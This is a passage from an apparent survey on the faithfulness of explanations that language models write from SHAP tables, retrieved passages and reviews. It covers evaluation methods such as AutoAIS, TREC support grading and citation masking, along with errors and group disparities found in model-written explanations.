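Cedro and Martens distinguish a *description*, which lists what influenced a prediction, from a *narrative*, which explains why it happened. They argue that people understand narratives better and that a narrative should state causes and effects. A SHAP table doesn't contain enough information for a narrative, because it shows that a low balance raised the estimated risk by 0.09 but not why a low balance would make someone less likely to repay.

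The language model has to supply its own reasons for the features' effects. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ask it for short suggestions about why each feature might have had its effect, and call these *assumptions*. In one example, a football team's two goals raise its chance of having the player of the match, and the assumption is that goals are a key part of a team's performance. This is reasonable, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge, so checking ranks, signs and values can't confirm or refute it.

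Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same for the loan when it wrote that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion". The random forest's decision rules, learned from earlier applications, associate low balances with bad loans but include no concept of a financial cushion. The lack of a cushion may well be the reason for that association, but the reason could also be something else, such as irregular income. Combining "the balance raised the estimate" and "because you have little to fall back on" in one sentence makes the second claim seem as well supported as the first.

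The language model also sees the full profile, so it can mention features that have no score. The random forest used 17 features, so the language model saw 14 values without scores. Van den Bulck and colleagues counted how often five language models mentioned such features. For German Credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 8.4 percent of them, or slightly more than one per explanation. GPT-4.1 mentioned 0.4 percent, or about one feature in every 18 explanations. Both models received the same prompt, so the amount of extra material depends heavily on which model writes the explanation.

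The models tended to mention extra features whose values sounded favorable. They did not choose these features by their influence, which the prompt didn't include. In explanations of law school rejections, they mentioned college grades in 45 percent of cases when the grades were above the average for accepted applicants and in 25 percent when they were below it. This may make a rejection kinder to read, but it can also suggest that a feature mattered to the decision when it hardly did.

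The profile can even introduce features into the explanation that the prediction did not use. The prompt for a student dataset included each student's health but stated that the prediction had not used it. GPT-4o-mini still mentioned health for 27.9 percent of students in poor health, and in nearly half of those cases it wrote that health affected the outcome.

A narrower prompt would prevent some of this. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' four-row table gives values and averages for the scored features only, so the language model has no unscored values to use. But Van den Bulck and colleagues include an instruction to tell people what to do next. This gives the language model a reason to look beyond the top three features, because those may be impossible to change or already in the applicant's favor. That is probably why Claude suggested a smaller loan even though the prompt gave no score for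 the loan amount.

### NEURON: explanations for heart failure

The reason to add outside knowledge is stronger in medicine, because a doctor will want to know what a score means for the patient. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in the hospital. The language model that writes the explanation receives the SHAP scores, the patient's values, the doctors' notes, a database of medical terms and a hand-made guide to 18 clinical measurements. The guide gives typical danger thresholds and the direction of each risk.

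NEURON combines templates with free text. A program lists the important features with their values and effects, so the language model doesn't have to interpret the signs of the scores. The language model, Qwen2.5 14B, then combines all the material into a summary. In one example, the summary links high blood urea to a condition in which heart and kidney problems worsen each other, and low urine output to poor blood flow to the kidneys. SHAP can show that the two measurements raised the predicted risk, but these medical interpretations come from the other material or from the language model's training.

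The explanations mentioned features that made up 94.2 percent of the attribution counted. That total excluded very small scores and the features that the system derives from its map of medical terms, which have no readable meaning. A feature also counted as mentioned even if the explanation got its effect wrong. Only 71.8 percent of features passed a stricter measure that required the correct name, value and direction. Some of the failures may not be the language model's mistakes, because the researchers compared the explanations with recalculated SHAP scores that differed slightly from those in the prompt.

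Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report "human-aligned" ratings, which come from another language model, gpt-oss-20b. It compared NEURON's explanations with a plain text version of the SHAP scores:

| Rating (0 to 1) | SHAP as text | NEURON |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Medical plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Helps make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
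| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Almost all of the improvement in the average comes from the last three ratings. Faithfulness rose by only 0.008, well within the variation between runs. A language model rated the explanations clearer and more useful than a list of scores. These ratings don't show that doctors would agree, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to test this with clinicians.

The faithfulness rating is also hard to trust. It is meant to measure whether an explanation reflects the model's inputs without inventing causes, so the plain SHAP text, which restates the scores, should rate very highly. The judge gave it only 0.753. Variation in the recalculated scores may explain part of this, but if the judge can't recognize a direct restatement as faithful, its ratings of more elaborate texts are probably unreliable too.

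The averages cover 30 runs, apparently all for the same patient's stay, so they show how much the text varies between runs, not how well the system works across patients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the language model still added information found in none of its sources, despite strict instructions. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart and blood pressure, when the data showed the patient was receiving neither.

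## How can one test whether an explanation stays true to its evidence?

Researchers learn more by comparing each part of an explanation with the evidence than by rating the whole. An overall rating, like the one a language model gave NEURON's summaries, doesn't show which statement is wrong. A part is a feature in text written from a SHAP table, and usually a sentence in text written from passages.

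### Does the passage support the sentence?

Most tests of cited text derive from a standard that *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) set for human judges. Under this standard, called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), a sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with "According to P, s". In the paper's example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. A listener would accept that, according to this source, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the source does not include his age.

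Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, automated the standard. Their version, AutoAIS, has four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Have an entailment model estimate, for each evidence passage, the probability that the passage implies the sentence.
4. Keep the highest probability for each sentence and average these over the text.

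AutoAIS = average over sentences s of [ highest p(e implies s) among passages e ]

Suppose an explanation has three sentences about the museum, and their highest probabilities are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.15. AutoAIS is the average, 0.65. A simpler version counts a sentence as supported if its probability is at least 0.5, the cut-off in *Attributed Question Answering* (2022). It reports the share of sentences supported, here two out of three. Slobodkin and colleagues compared both versions with human judgments and found that the simpler one agreed with them more closely.

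The second step matters because a sentence such as "He was 25 years old" has no definite meaning without the sentences before it. Rashkin and colleagues point out that even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is incomplete, because the date is missing. Many tests skip the rewriting, although it changed the results a good deal in the *LAQuer* experiments.

The fourth step can wrongly reject a sentence whose support is spread across several passages. If one passage gave Harrison's date of birth and another the album's release date, neither alone would imply that he was 25, and the sentence would fail. Long documents cause the same problem when an entailment model has to read them in pieces. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) made one model read documents this way. Where a claim combined wording from different pieces, the model changed its verdict from "supported" to "unsupported"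 in more than 10 percent of cases on 8 of 11 datasets.

### How close the scores come to human judgment

Gao and colleagues also had people apply the original standard. They compared their own system, RARR, with an older trained editor called EFEC and part of Google's chatbot LaMDA. All three search for sources for a finished text and then rewrite the text to fit them. The table gives the percentage of support after rewriting.

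| System | Factual answers: AutoAIS / people | Reasoning: AutoAIS / people | Conversation: AutoAIS / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 64.3 / 48.3 | 58.6 / 51.7 | 47.4 / 48.7 |
| LaMDA | 49.9 / 30.4 | 43.2 / 27.0 | 36.2 / 27.1 |
| RARR | 54.9 / 43.4 | 45.1 / 31.5 | 29.4 / 28.3 |

AutoAIS usually overestimated how much of a text had support, by up to 19.5 points. It ranked the systems in the same order as people did on two of the three kinds of text, so it seems better suited to comparing systems than to estimating support.

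### Sentences with partial support

A yes-or-no test also cannot show that a sentence is partly supported. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) therefore used three grades in a competition between systems that write answers from retrieved documents: full support (worth 1), partial support (0.5) and no support (0). One sentence in the data stated that John Mayer was 11 years older than Taylor Swift and that the age difference strained their relationship. The cited passage mentioned the age difference but not the strain, so the sentence was graded as partial support.

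They report two scores. If an answer has one sentence with partial support, one with full support and one with no citation, then

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 citations = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 sentences = 0.50

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept these grades and weights for the next competition. The weights are crude because a sentence gets half credit whether the cited document supports its main point or only a minor detail. In both years, judges checked only the first document that each sentence cited, so a sentence could lose credit because its support was in the second document.

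Thakur and colleagues had human judges and GPT-4o grade how well a passage supported a sentence in 6,742 pairs. Their grades matched for 56 percent of the pairs. The human judges graded 35 percent of the pairs "no support", while GPT-4o gave that grade to only 18 percent, often because it chose "partial support" instead. Agreement rose to 72 percent when other judges, working on different topics, could see GPT-4o's grade first, probably in part because the grade influenced them.

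Not every disagreement was GPT-4o's error. Another person regraded a sample of the disagreements. For pairs that the first judges had graded without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the first judge 31 percent. In one case, a judge had given "no support" to a sentence stating that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage included exactly that information.

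Newer language models often agree with people more closely, but the results depend on the task. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash graded how well quotations supported medical claims. It agreed with one annotator on 91 percent of 70 pairs and with the other on 89 percent, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In every disagreement, the model was stricter than the person. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 missed only one of 46 claims that one annotator considered unsupported, but it rejected 12 claims that another annotator accepted, mostly borderline overstatements. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers checked 80 claims from long reports and agreed with the language model only 69 percent of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. The model was more lenient in 85 percent of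 the disagreements.

Adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct a support score, because judges can be too strict or too lenient. Judges with similar accuracy can also reject different claims. Two evaluators that Godbole and Jia tested had average accuracies of 77.4 and 76.2 percent, but on 5 of 14 datasets they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. Some apparent errors may come from the benchmarks themselves, in which *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous examples and wrong labels.

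### What entailment tests get wrong

Entailment tests rely too much on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, Godbole and Jia's evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. If a writer copied a sentence about the museum but changed 1998 to 1989, an evaluator could easily miss the error. The evaluators also tended to reject correct claims that used different words from the source.

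*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) also found that the most common error on general text was relying on shared wording. On scientific claims, the usual error was rejecting a claim unless the evidence explicitly stated every part of it. *ExpertQA* (2023) found that AutoAIS rejected many claims that people accepted, because people fill small gaps in the evidence with what they already know.

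A system can also easily get a perfect score without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues note that it could replace its text with a copy of any source, while a harmless remark such as "I agree" would lower its score. They also note that a sentence can mislead through what it implies. If a source reports that a flood destroyed all of a museum's paintings, "The flood destroyed some of the paintings" follows logically but wrongly suggests that others survived.

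### Comparing a narrative with its table

Entailment tests are awkward for SHAP tables. Whether "the loan's length was the main obstacle" follows from +0.14 depends on the other rows and on what a plus sign means. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instead turn the narrative back into a table. An extraction model, GPT-4o, reads the narrative and a list of the features without their SHAP values. For each feature the narrative mentions, it records four items:

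- The rank that the narrative implies.
- The sign, or direction of the effect.
- The feature's value, if the narrative gives one.
- Any assumption about why the feature had this effect.

A program compares the first three items with the original table and calculates a separate accuracy for each:

accuracy = correct items / items stated

Suppose the bank sends the loan applicant this faulty paragraph: "Your account balance was the main reason for the refusal. The loan's length of 48 months came second, and your 'critical' credit history also counted against you." It ranks the first two features in the wrong order, reverses the effect of the credit history, and leaves out that the balance was low.

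| Feature | Rank: text / table | Sign: text / table | Value: text / table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 1 / 2 | + / + | not stated / low |
| Loan length | 2 / 1 | + / + | 48 / 48 |
| Credit history | 3 / 3 | + / − | critical / critical |
| **Accuracy** | **1/3** | **2/3** | **2/2** |

A single swap produces two rank errors, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues advise caution in reading rank accuracy. They do not penalize the missing balance, because they did not want to push writers into filling their stories with numbers. However, under the same rule, a story can leave out whole features without penalty. "The main reason was the loan's length of 48 months" would get full marks on all three measures, even though it leaves out two of the three features. A measure of coverage, like the one Feldhus and colleagues use, would detect the omission.

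The test also does not penalize invented features, because the calculation skips any feature the extraction model finds that is not in the dataset. The test records only the order of the features, so a text would get the same score whether it described the loan's length as overwhelmingly important or as barely more important than the balance.

### Can the extraction model be trusted?

To check the extraction model, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features before giving the tables to the writer. The model found a rank or sign error in each of the 60 resulting narratives. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by people. Seven of these contained mistakes or ambiguous wording, leaving one false alarm among the 53 narratives that the researchers took to be correct.

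These are good results, but shuffling a table usually creates several errors, and detecting one is enough to flag a narrative, so the check doesn't measure how often the extraction model would miss a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct paragraph.

The researchers then scored narratives written by GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large about football, credit and student data. They repeated each test four times, and the table shows the range of results.

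| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four language models | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| People on the research team | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.95 |

The language models were about as accurate as people on signs and slightly more accurate on values, but most were less accurate on ranks. When the prompt gave the same data but fewer instructions, Llama's rank accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.64 and its sign accuracy from 0.96 to 0.77.

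These scores come from sensible tables. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the four features and flipped every sign, then compared the narratives with the true table. A model that followed the false table exactly would have scored zero on sign accuracy. The models scored between 15 and 31 percent, so they had changed many signs back. In the student data, they did this most often for the number of classes a student had previously failed, a feature whose flipped signs were hard to justify. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the models relied on their general knowledge instead of the table. Changing a sign back made the narrative less faithful to the evidence the model had received but more accurate about the original scores.

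Measuring a narrative's similarity to one written by a person would be a poor substitute for this test, since a narrative with its signs reversed still uses nearly the same words. The false tables lowered the average similarity by at most 0.011, from about 0.92 or 0.93 for ordinary narratives.

### Assumptions that no table can confirm

Since the table can't confirm an assumption, such as Claude's remark about a "limited financial cushion", Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to judge assumptions by their *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a sentence is to a language model:

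perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each pᵢ is the probability the model gives to word i, given the words before it. If every word has a probability of ¼, the perplexity is 4. For Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

The method worked when the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to make them unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. It was much less useful on the narratives written from false tables. Perplexity should have risen there, because the writers had to justify false effects, but it fell for Llama 3 and Mistral Large. The researchers think the writers found plausible-sounding reasons for the false effects. Even a more reliable version of the method would measure only how plausible an assumption sounds.

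### Hiding the citations

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, test citations by removing them and asking people to put them back. They took 100 political claims, each with a verdict such as "false" and a list of evidence passages. Either people or a language model chose the relevant passages. In both cases the model then wrote an explanation that cited them, so only the choice of evidence differs.

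The test has three steps:

1. Pick one evidence passage and delete its citation from the explanation.
2. Show an annotator the passage and the whole explanation, and ask which sentences should cite it. The answer can be none, one or several.
3. Compare the annotator's choice with the sentences that originally cited the passage.

One explanation concerns a claim that Facebook donates a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy. The hidden citation belongs to a passage stating that Facebook makes no such donations. Suppose that the annotator marks the sentence that originally cited it and also a sentence about how harmless such posts look. *Precision* is the share of marked sentences that are correct, here ½. *Recall* is the share of original citations that the annotator restored, here 1. The final score combines them:

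F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × ½ × 1 / 1½ = 0.67

Because the annotator sees the whole explanation, nobody has to rewrite its sentences to stand alone. Five people judged each explanation, with one hidden passage per claim. Xing and colleagues also had language models do the same task, both for those passages and for every cited passage. These are the average F1 scores:

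| Writer and source of evidence | People | GPT-4, same passages | GPT-4, all passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, evidence chosen by people | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4, evidence chosen by GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5, evidence chosen by people | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5, evidence chosen by GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2, evidence chosen by people | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
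| Llama 2, evidence chosen by Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Even for the best explanations, people often could not restore the citations correctly. Of the automatic annotators, GPT-4 agreed with people most, scoring 0.65 out of 1. Other language models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, and two entailment models scored 0.34 and 0.29, probably because they saw each sentence without its context. These scores somewhat overstate the agreement, because a person and a model that choose different wrong sentences count as agreeing.

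Xing and colleagues conclude from automatic scores that evidence chosen by people leads to better citations. But their human annotators found no such advantage and, for GPT-4's explanations, scored the machine-chosen evidence higher. When GPT-4 scored the same passages, it rated the human-chosen evidence higher, so an agreement of 0.65 was not enough to settle which kind of evidence worked better.

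They also report that every citation was accurate in 31 percent of GPT-4's explanations when people chose the evidence and in 9 percent when GPT-4 did. They counted a citation as accurate if its F1 was at least 0.6, with GPT-4 as the annotator. With GPT-3.5 as the annotator, the figures were 66 and 35 percent. Part of the gap between human-chosen and GPT-4-chosen evidence arises because people chose about three passages per claim and GPT-4 chose about five. If each citation had a 70 percent chance of passing, all three would pass 34 percent of the time, but all five would pass only 17 percent of the time.

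A reader can also restore a citation even when the sentence misreports its source. If the explanation had said that Facebook *does* pay for shares, most annotators would still have found the right passage from the topic. An entailment test would probably catch that mistake. Conversely, an annotator may mark a sentence that repeats a cited point without citing it again, which lowers the score of an explanation that contains no error.

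Asking readers how helpful an explanation is doesn't replace these tests. Xing and colleagues found that when people had chosen the evidence, readers rated GPT-3.5's explanations at 72 out of 100 and GPT-4's at 67, although GPT-3.5's citations were less accurate.

### The explained model is missing from every test

The entailment, extraction and masking tests all compare the text with the selected evidence, without running or inspecting the model being explained. In the fact-checking experiment, the test worked even though the verdicts came from the dataset and not from a model.

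AutoAIS gives full credit to a source that RARR finds after the text is written, even when RARR leaves the sentence unchanged and the source therefore cannot have influenced it. Similarly, a loan narrative that copies a false table perfectly gets full marks for rank, sign and value. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues could tell that their tables were false only because they had kept the true ones, and a bank with a single table cannot make that comparison.

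## Where do the explanations depart from their evidence, and why?

When a language model misreports the direction of a score, it usually presents something that helped a person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues found this pattern in five language models' explanations of 400 unfavorable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets. The datasets covered the German loan applications, employees in Saudi Arabia, students in Portugal and law school applicants in the United States. In each dataset, a random forest estimated the risk of a bad outcome, and the researchers assigned a decision based on that risk. An employee likely to quit was denied a promotion, a student likely to fail got compulsory remedial classes, and an applicant likely to fail the bar exam was rejected.

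Each prompt listed the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table gives the share of values, directions and ranks that the texts reported correctly.

| Writer model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

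All five models copied values fairly well, but they differed widely on direction. Age alone doesn't explain the small models' poor results, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 but Ministral 14B is from December 2025.

In 86 percent of the errors in direction, the model presented a favorable feature as a reason for the decision. The smaller models made this error with 51 to 59 percent of favorable features, and Claude with 3 percent. The smaller models' texts were therefore about as accurate as random guessing on the direction of favorable features.

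Errors in rank were usually milder. In 82 percent of them, the text named the right three features in the wrong order. In most of the others, it placed a lower-ranked feature in the top three, and the two smallest models made 91 percent of those errors.

### Expectations that override the table

Three favorable values in the German loan data sound unfavorable: no checking account, no known savings, and a "critical" credit history. They account for 43 percent of the errors in direction on that dataset. GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 percent of the time. All the models received the signs of the scores and an explanation of what the signs meant, so GPT-4o-mini had the information it needed.

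The clearest example comes from the Saudi employees, where having one to five years of work experience lowered the estimated risk of quitting for everyone in that range. GPT-4o-mini reversed the effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The random forest had learned a different pattern, though GPT-4o-mini's assumption is reasonable for employees in general. An employee who trusted the explanation might wait for more experience before trying again, even though their short work history had counted in their favor.

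Expectations also affected the order. In the loan explanations, GPT-4o-mini put the state of the checking account first regardless of its SHAP rank.

An earlier experiment supports this account. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues flipped the signs of the scores in their tables, the models writing the explanations changed back far more of them than the roughly 4 percent expected from ordinary mistakes. The models' general knowledge agreed with the original scores there, but in the Saudi case the scores they were given were genuine, so the same tendency made the explanation wrong.

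Models that explain their own answers make a similar mistake when a feature's name suggests the wrong effect. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asking one model, Gemma 2 9B, to give a reason with each effect it reported evidently did little to make it check its claims. The agreement between its reported effects and its SHAP values rose only from 50.0 to 57.2 percent.

### Reasons invented to fit the decision

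For a third of the Portuguese students, all three listed features pushed the prediction toward passing. They still got remedial classes, probably because a 10 percent risk of failing was enough to be assigned them. A correct explanation would tell these students that the three features lowered their estimated risk, but not below 10 percent.

Ministral 14B and Mistral Large often described the favorable features as risks. They told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The models had to explain why the student was required to take remedial classes, but none of the three features was a reason. General knowledge can't explain why they misread a clean record, since anyone would expect one to help.

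The attribution step is partly responsible. A SHAP explanation starts from an average estimate and adds the effects of all the features, but the language model received only the three largest effects, without the starting average or the smaller effects that may have pushed the estimate toward failure. The prompt included the threshold, so the language model could have answered correctly, but the list of features gave it little help in doing so.

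GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts as well. In explanations for Saudi employees with outside job offers, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and suggested that this showed a lack of confidence in their current role. The prompt included, for comparison, the most common value for outside offers among employees approved for promotion, and the model used that value as if it described the employee.

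An employee would probably notice this mistake, because people know whether they have other job offers. They can't notice a reversed direction in the same way, because their own experience doesn't show them how the random forest used their work history.

Van den Bulck and colleagues identified the two causes by reading the faulty texts, but the causes are often hard to separate. A model might call a "critical" credit history a problem because the word sounds bad, or because the model has to justify a refusal. Favorable decisions would help separate the two causes, because the model would have no refusal to justify, but the study covered only unfavorable ones.

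### Unequal effects on social groups

These errors can fall more heavily on one social group even if the language model ignores group membership. To find out when this happens, Van den Bulck and colleagues varied what the prompts revealed about *protected attributes*, such as sex, race, age and health, which the random forests did not use. One version of each prompt included these attributes, another omitted them, and a third gave a false value for one of them. If the text changes when only that value is changed, the attribute caused the change. Otherwise, any difference between groups must come from the rest of the profile.

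GPT-4o-mini's mistake about work experience came from the rest of the profile. In the sample, 53 percent of women and 26 percent of men had one to five years of experience. The model therefore got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. It got the direction right for 34 percent of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 percent of older ones. Relabeling the younger employees as older hardly changed their result (32 percent), so the age label did not cause this gap.

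The invented reasons were unequal in the same way. When the prompt left out the protected attributes, Ministral 14B reported directions correctly 56 percent of the time for students in poor health and 75 percent of the time for the others. The model tended to invent risks when a student had three favorable features, which was more common among students in poor health (44 percent, compared with 25 percent).

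For loans, GPT-4o-mini tended to put the checking account first, but that was less often the most important feature for women than for men. As a result, the model named the right top feature for 65 percent of women and 90 percent of men.

The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, none of them in texts by Claude or GPT-4.1. They attribute all 19 to plausible falsehoods, but they list the cause of six as unclear. With 100 cases per dataset, they could not rule out smaller differences in texts by Claude and GPT-4.1.

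Hiding the protected attributes did not remove these differences and sometimes made the texts worse. GPT-4o-mini replaced the value for outside job offers in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the attributes and in 20 when it did not. For women, the overall accuracy of the values fell from 95.6 to 84.2 percent. The researchers don't explain why hiding an employee's sex, age and health would lead a model to misstate job offers more often.

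### Differences in coverage and tone

An explanation can report its evidence correctly and still give some people less information. Claude's explanations showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups, but they accounted for 17 of the 34 differences in the features mentioned. The label itself usually caused these differences in mentions.

In the law school explanations, Claude assured 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white applicants that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". When the researchers relabeled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the rate for this group fell to 10 percent.

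The disclaimers took up space in texts limited to 250 words. Explanations with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7 percent of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6 percent for explanations without one. For non-white applicants, the share was 28.0 percent when the prompt left out race and gender, and 14.7 percent when it included them.

The drop from 28.0 to 14.7 percent amounts to only about 0.4 features per explanation, because the random forest for law school used six features, which leaves three outside the top three. Claude still mentioned the top three features, which were the selected evidence, in every law school text, so the disclaimers displaced only background information. That information had no scores, and including it could have led readers to infer influences that the evidence did not show. It is still hard to justify giving applicants with identical profiles different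 explanations depending on their race.

The disclaimer also goes further than the prompt supported. The random forest did not use race, but features correlated with race can carry some of the same information, so "race played no role" may be inaccurate. An accurate disclaimer would be "The model did not receive your race."

How often GPT-4o-mini mentioned students' health also depended on the label. It did so in 2 percent of explanations for students in good health, and in 44 percent when the researchers changed the label to bad health.

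The differences in tone were fewer and smaller. The researchers counted positive and negative words and calculated

tone = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

GPT-4.1's explanations scored 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. Relabeling girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36, so the label was again the cause. In a text with 20 positive or negative words, changing one from positive to negative lowers the score by 0.10. The gap between girls and boys therefore amounts to less than one changed word per text, and the study did not test whether readers notice it. The word list comes from research on product reviews and counts "risk" as negative, even where a loan explanation can hardly avoid the word.

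### Explanations for recommended products

Departures from evidence are harder to measure when the evidence is a person's taste. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six systems that explain why a customer would like or dislike a product, using Amazon reviews from five product categories. One language model split each customer's review into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and another compared these with the generated explanation. *Precision* measures how much of the explanation the review supports, and *recall* measures how much of the review the explanation covers.

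The explanations mostly made different points from the text they were compared with: precision ranged from 4.4 to 32.9 percent and recall from 0.3 to 29.9 percent. They still sounded like the right kind of text, and they scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

Kabongo and Guigue describe all six systems as generating text from what they have learned about customers and products, without first selecting evidence. They mention G-Refer, which does retrieve evidence first, but do not test it. Their results therefore show how systems without an evidence step perform, but not how often a retrieve-then-explain pipeline departs from its evidence.

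Low precision also doesn't mean that the rest of each explanation was false, because the systems had to predict a review they had not seen. If a sweater is soft but the customer wrote only about its design, an explanation that mentions the softness loses precision, even though the customer may have liked it.

The ranking of the systems also depended on the scoring method. XRec, the newest of the six, had the highest precision in four of the five categories when a language model did the scoring, but the lowest in the same four when an entailment model did. Both methods gave low scores overall, but they don't show which system is most accurate.

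In *Rank, Don't Generate*, Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue (2026) propose avoiding invented statements by ranking statements from existing reviews by relevance and showing them to customers without rewriting them. Choosing the right statements remained difficult. When the candidates all concerned the recommended product, a simple method based on what the customer had mentioned before matched or beat a trained ranking model. A system that invents nothing can therefore still leave out what matters most to the customer.

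### True facts that are poor reasons

Wang and Liu (2026) included G-Refer in a later comparison. Their paper, *Beyond Factual Correctness*, studies explanations that are true of the product but don't fit the person. In one example, a reader who liked *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* gets a recommendation for *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine*. G-Refer's explanation is that the book captures the stress and pressure of office culture. In the review used for comparison, the reader praised the book's treatment of loneliness, its awkward humor and its gradual healing.

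For each system, Wang and Liu measured the share of mentioned features that were not true of the item and the share that did not fit the user's preferences. The table compares G-Refer with PURE, Wang and Liu's own system. Both select evidence first, but PURE favors evidence that matches what the user has liked before.

| Dataset | G-Refer: false / poor fit | PURE: false / poor fit |
|---|---|---|
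| Books | 11.2% / 45.5% | 9.8% / 16.8% |
| Movies and TV | 9.5% / 31.5% | 8.2% / 14.5% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 18.6% / 55.2% | 7.3% / 12.1% |

Most of what G-Refer mentioned was true, but a third to a half of it did not fit the user. In PURE, the choice of evidence mattered more than whether the facts were correct. When Wang and Liu gave PURE's writer all the available facts about the books, unfiltered, the share of false features rose only slightly, to 11.5 percent, but the share that fit the user poorly more than doubled, to 38.5 percent.

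A feature counted as fitting if the user had praised it before, or if it was similar enough in meaning to the average of what the user had praised. A "poor fit" could therefore be a feature the user disliked or one that was new to them. Human judges who compared pairs of explanations agreed with the measure in 74.5 to 84.2 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

Wang and Liu treat agreement with preferences as part of faithfulness, but it is closer to plausibility. Neither rate shows why the recommender recommended the book. If it chose the book because the reader had bought another novel set in an office, G-Refer's unwelcome explanation would be the faithful one. A system that selects only reasons the user will like could hide that reason.

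### Evidence for and against an answer

The opposite problem is omitting evidence against the decision. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, examined how often explanations mention words for and against the decision. DeepSeek-R1 sorted short encyclopedia descriptions, news articles and movie reviews into categories and wrote a self-explanation for each choice. A separate, simple classifier picked out up to five words in each text that supported a category and up to five that counted against it.

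| Dataset | Supporting words mentioned: right / wrong answers | Opposing words mentioned: right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 51.5% / 30.2% | 12.0% / 21.1% |
| News | 53.4% / 47.2% | 15.4% / 24.7% |
| Movie reviews | 27.7% / 21.2% | 13.0% / 19.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's explanations included more supporting words and fewer opposing words when its answers were right than when they were wrong. Patil concludes that explanations for wrong answers tend to draw on misleading cues in the text.

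However, Patil sometimes defines the opposing words relative to DeepSeek-R1's answer and sometimes relative to the simple classifier's, so it is unclear which answer they oppose. Suppose the classifier correctly labels an article "business" and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it "sports". The word "team" opposes the classifier's answer but supports DeepSeek-R1's, so an explanation from DeepSeek-R1 that mentions "team" just gives evidence for DeepSeek-R1's own answer.

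Another of Patil's tests fits this interpretation. Compared with removing random words from news articles, removing the opposing words corrected 270 of DeepSeek-R1's answers and made 98 correct ones wrong. If the words had opposed DeepSeek-R1's own answers, removing them should mostly have reinforced its mistakes.

Under either definition, the explanations for correct answers rarely mentioned opposing words, so a reader would usually learn why the answer was plausible but seldom see the evidence against it. Because the words came from a separate classifier, the study can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 relied on any particular word.

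### Five kinds of error

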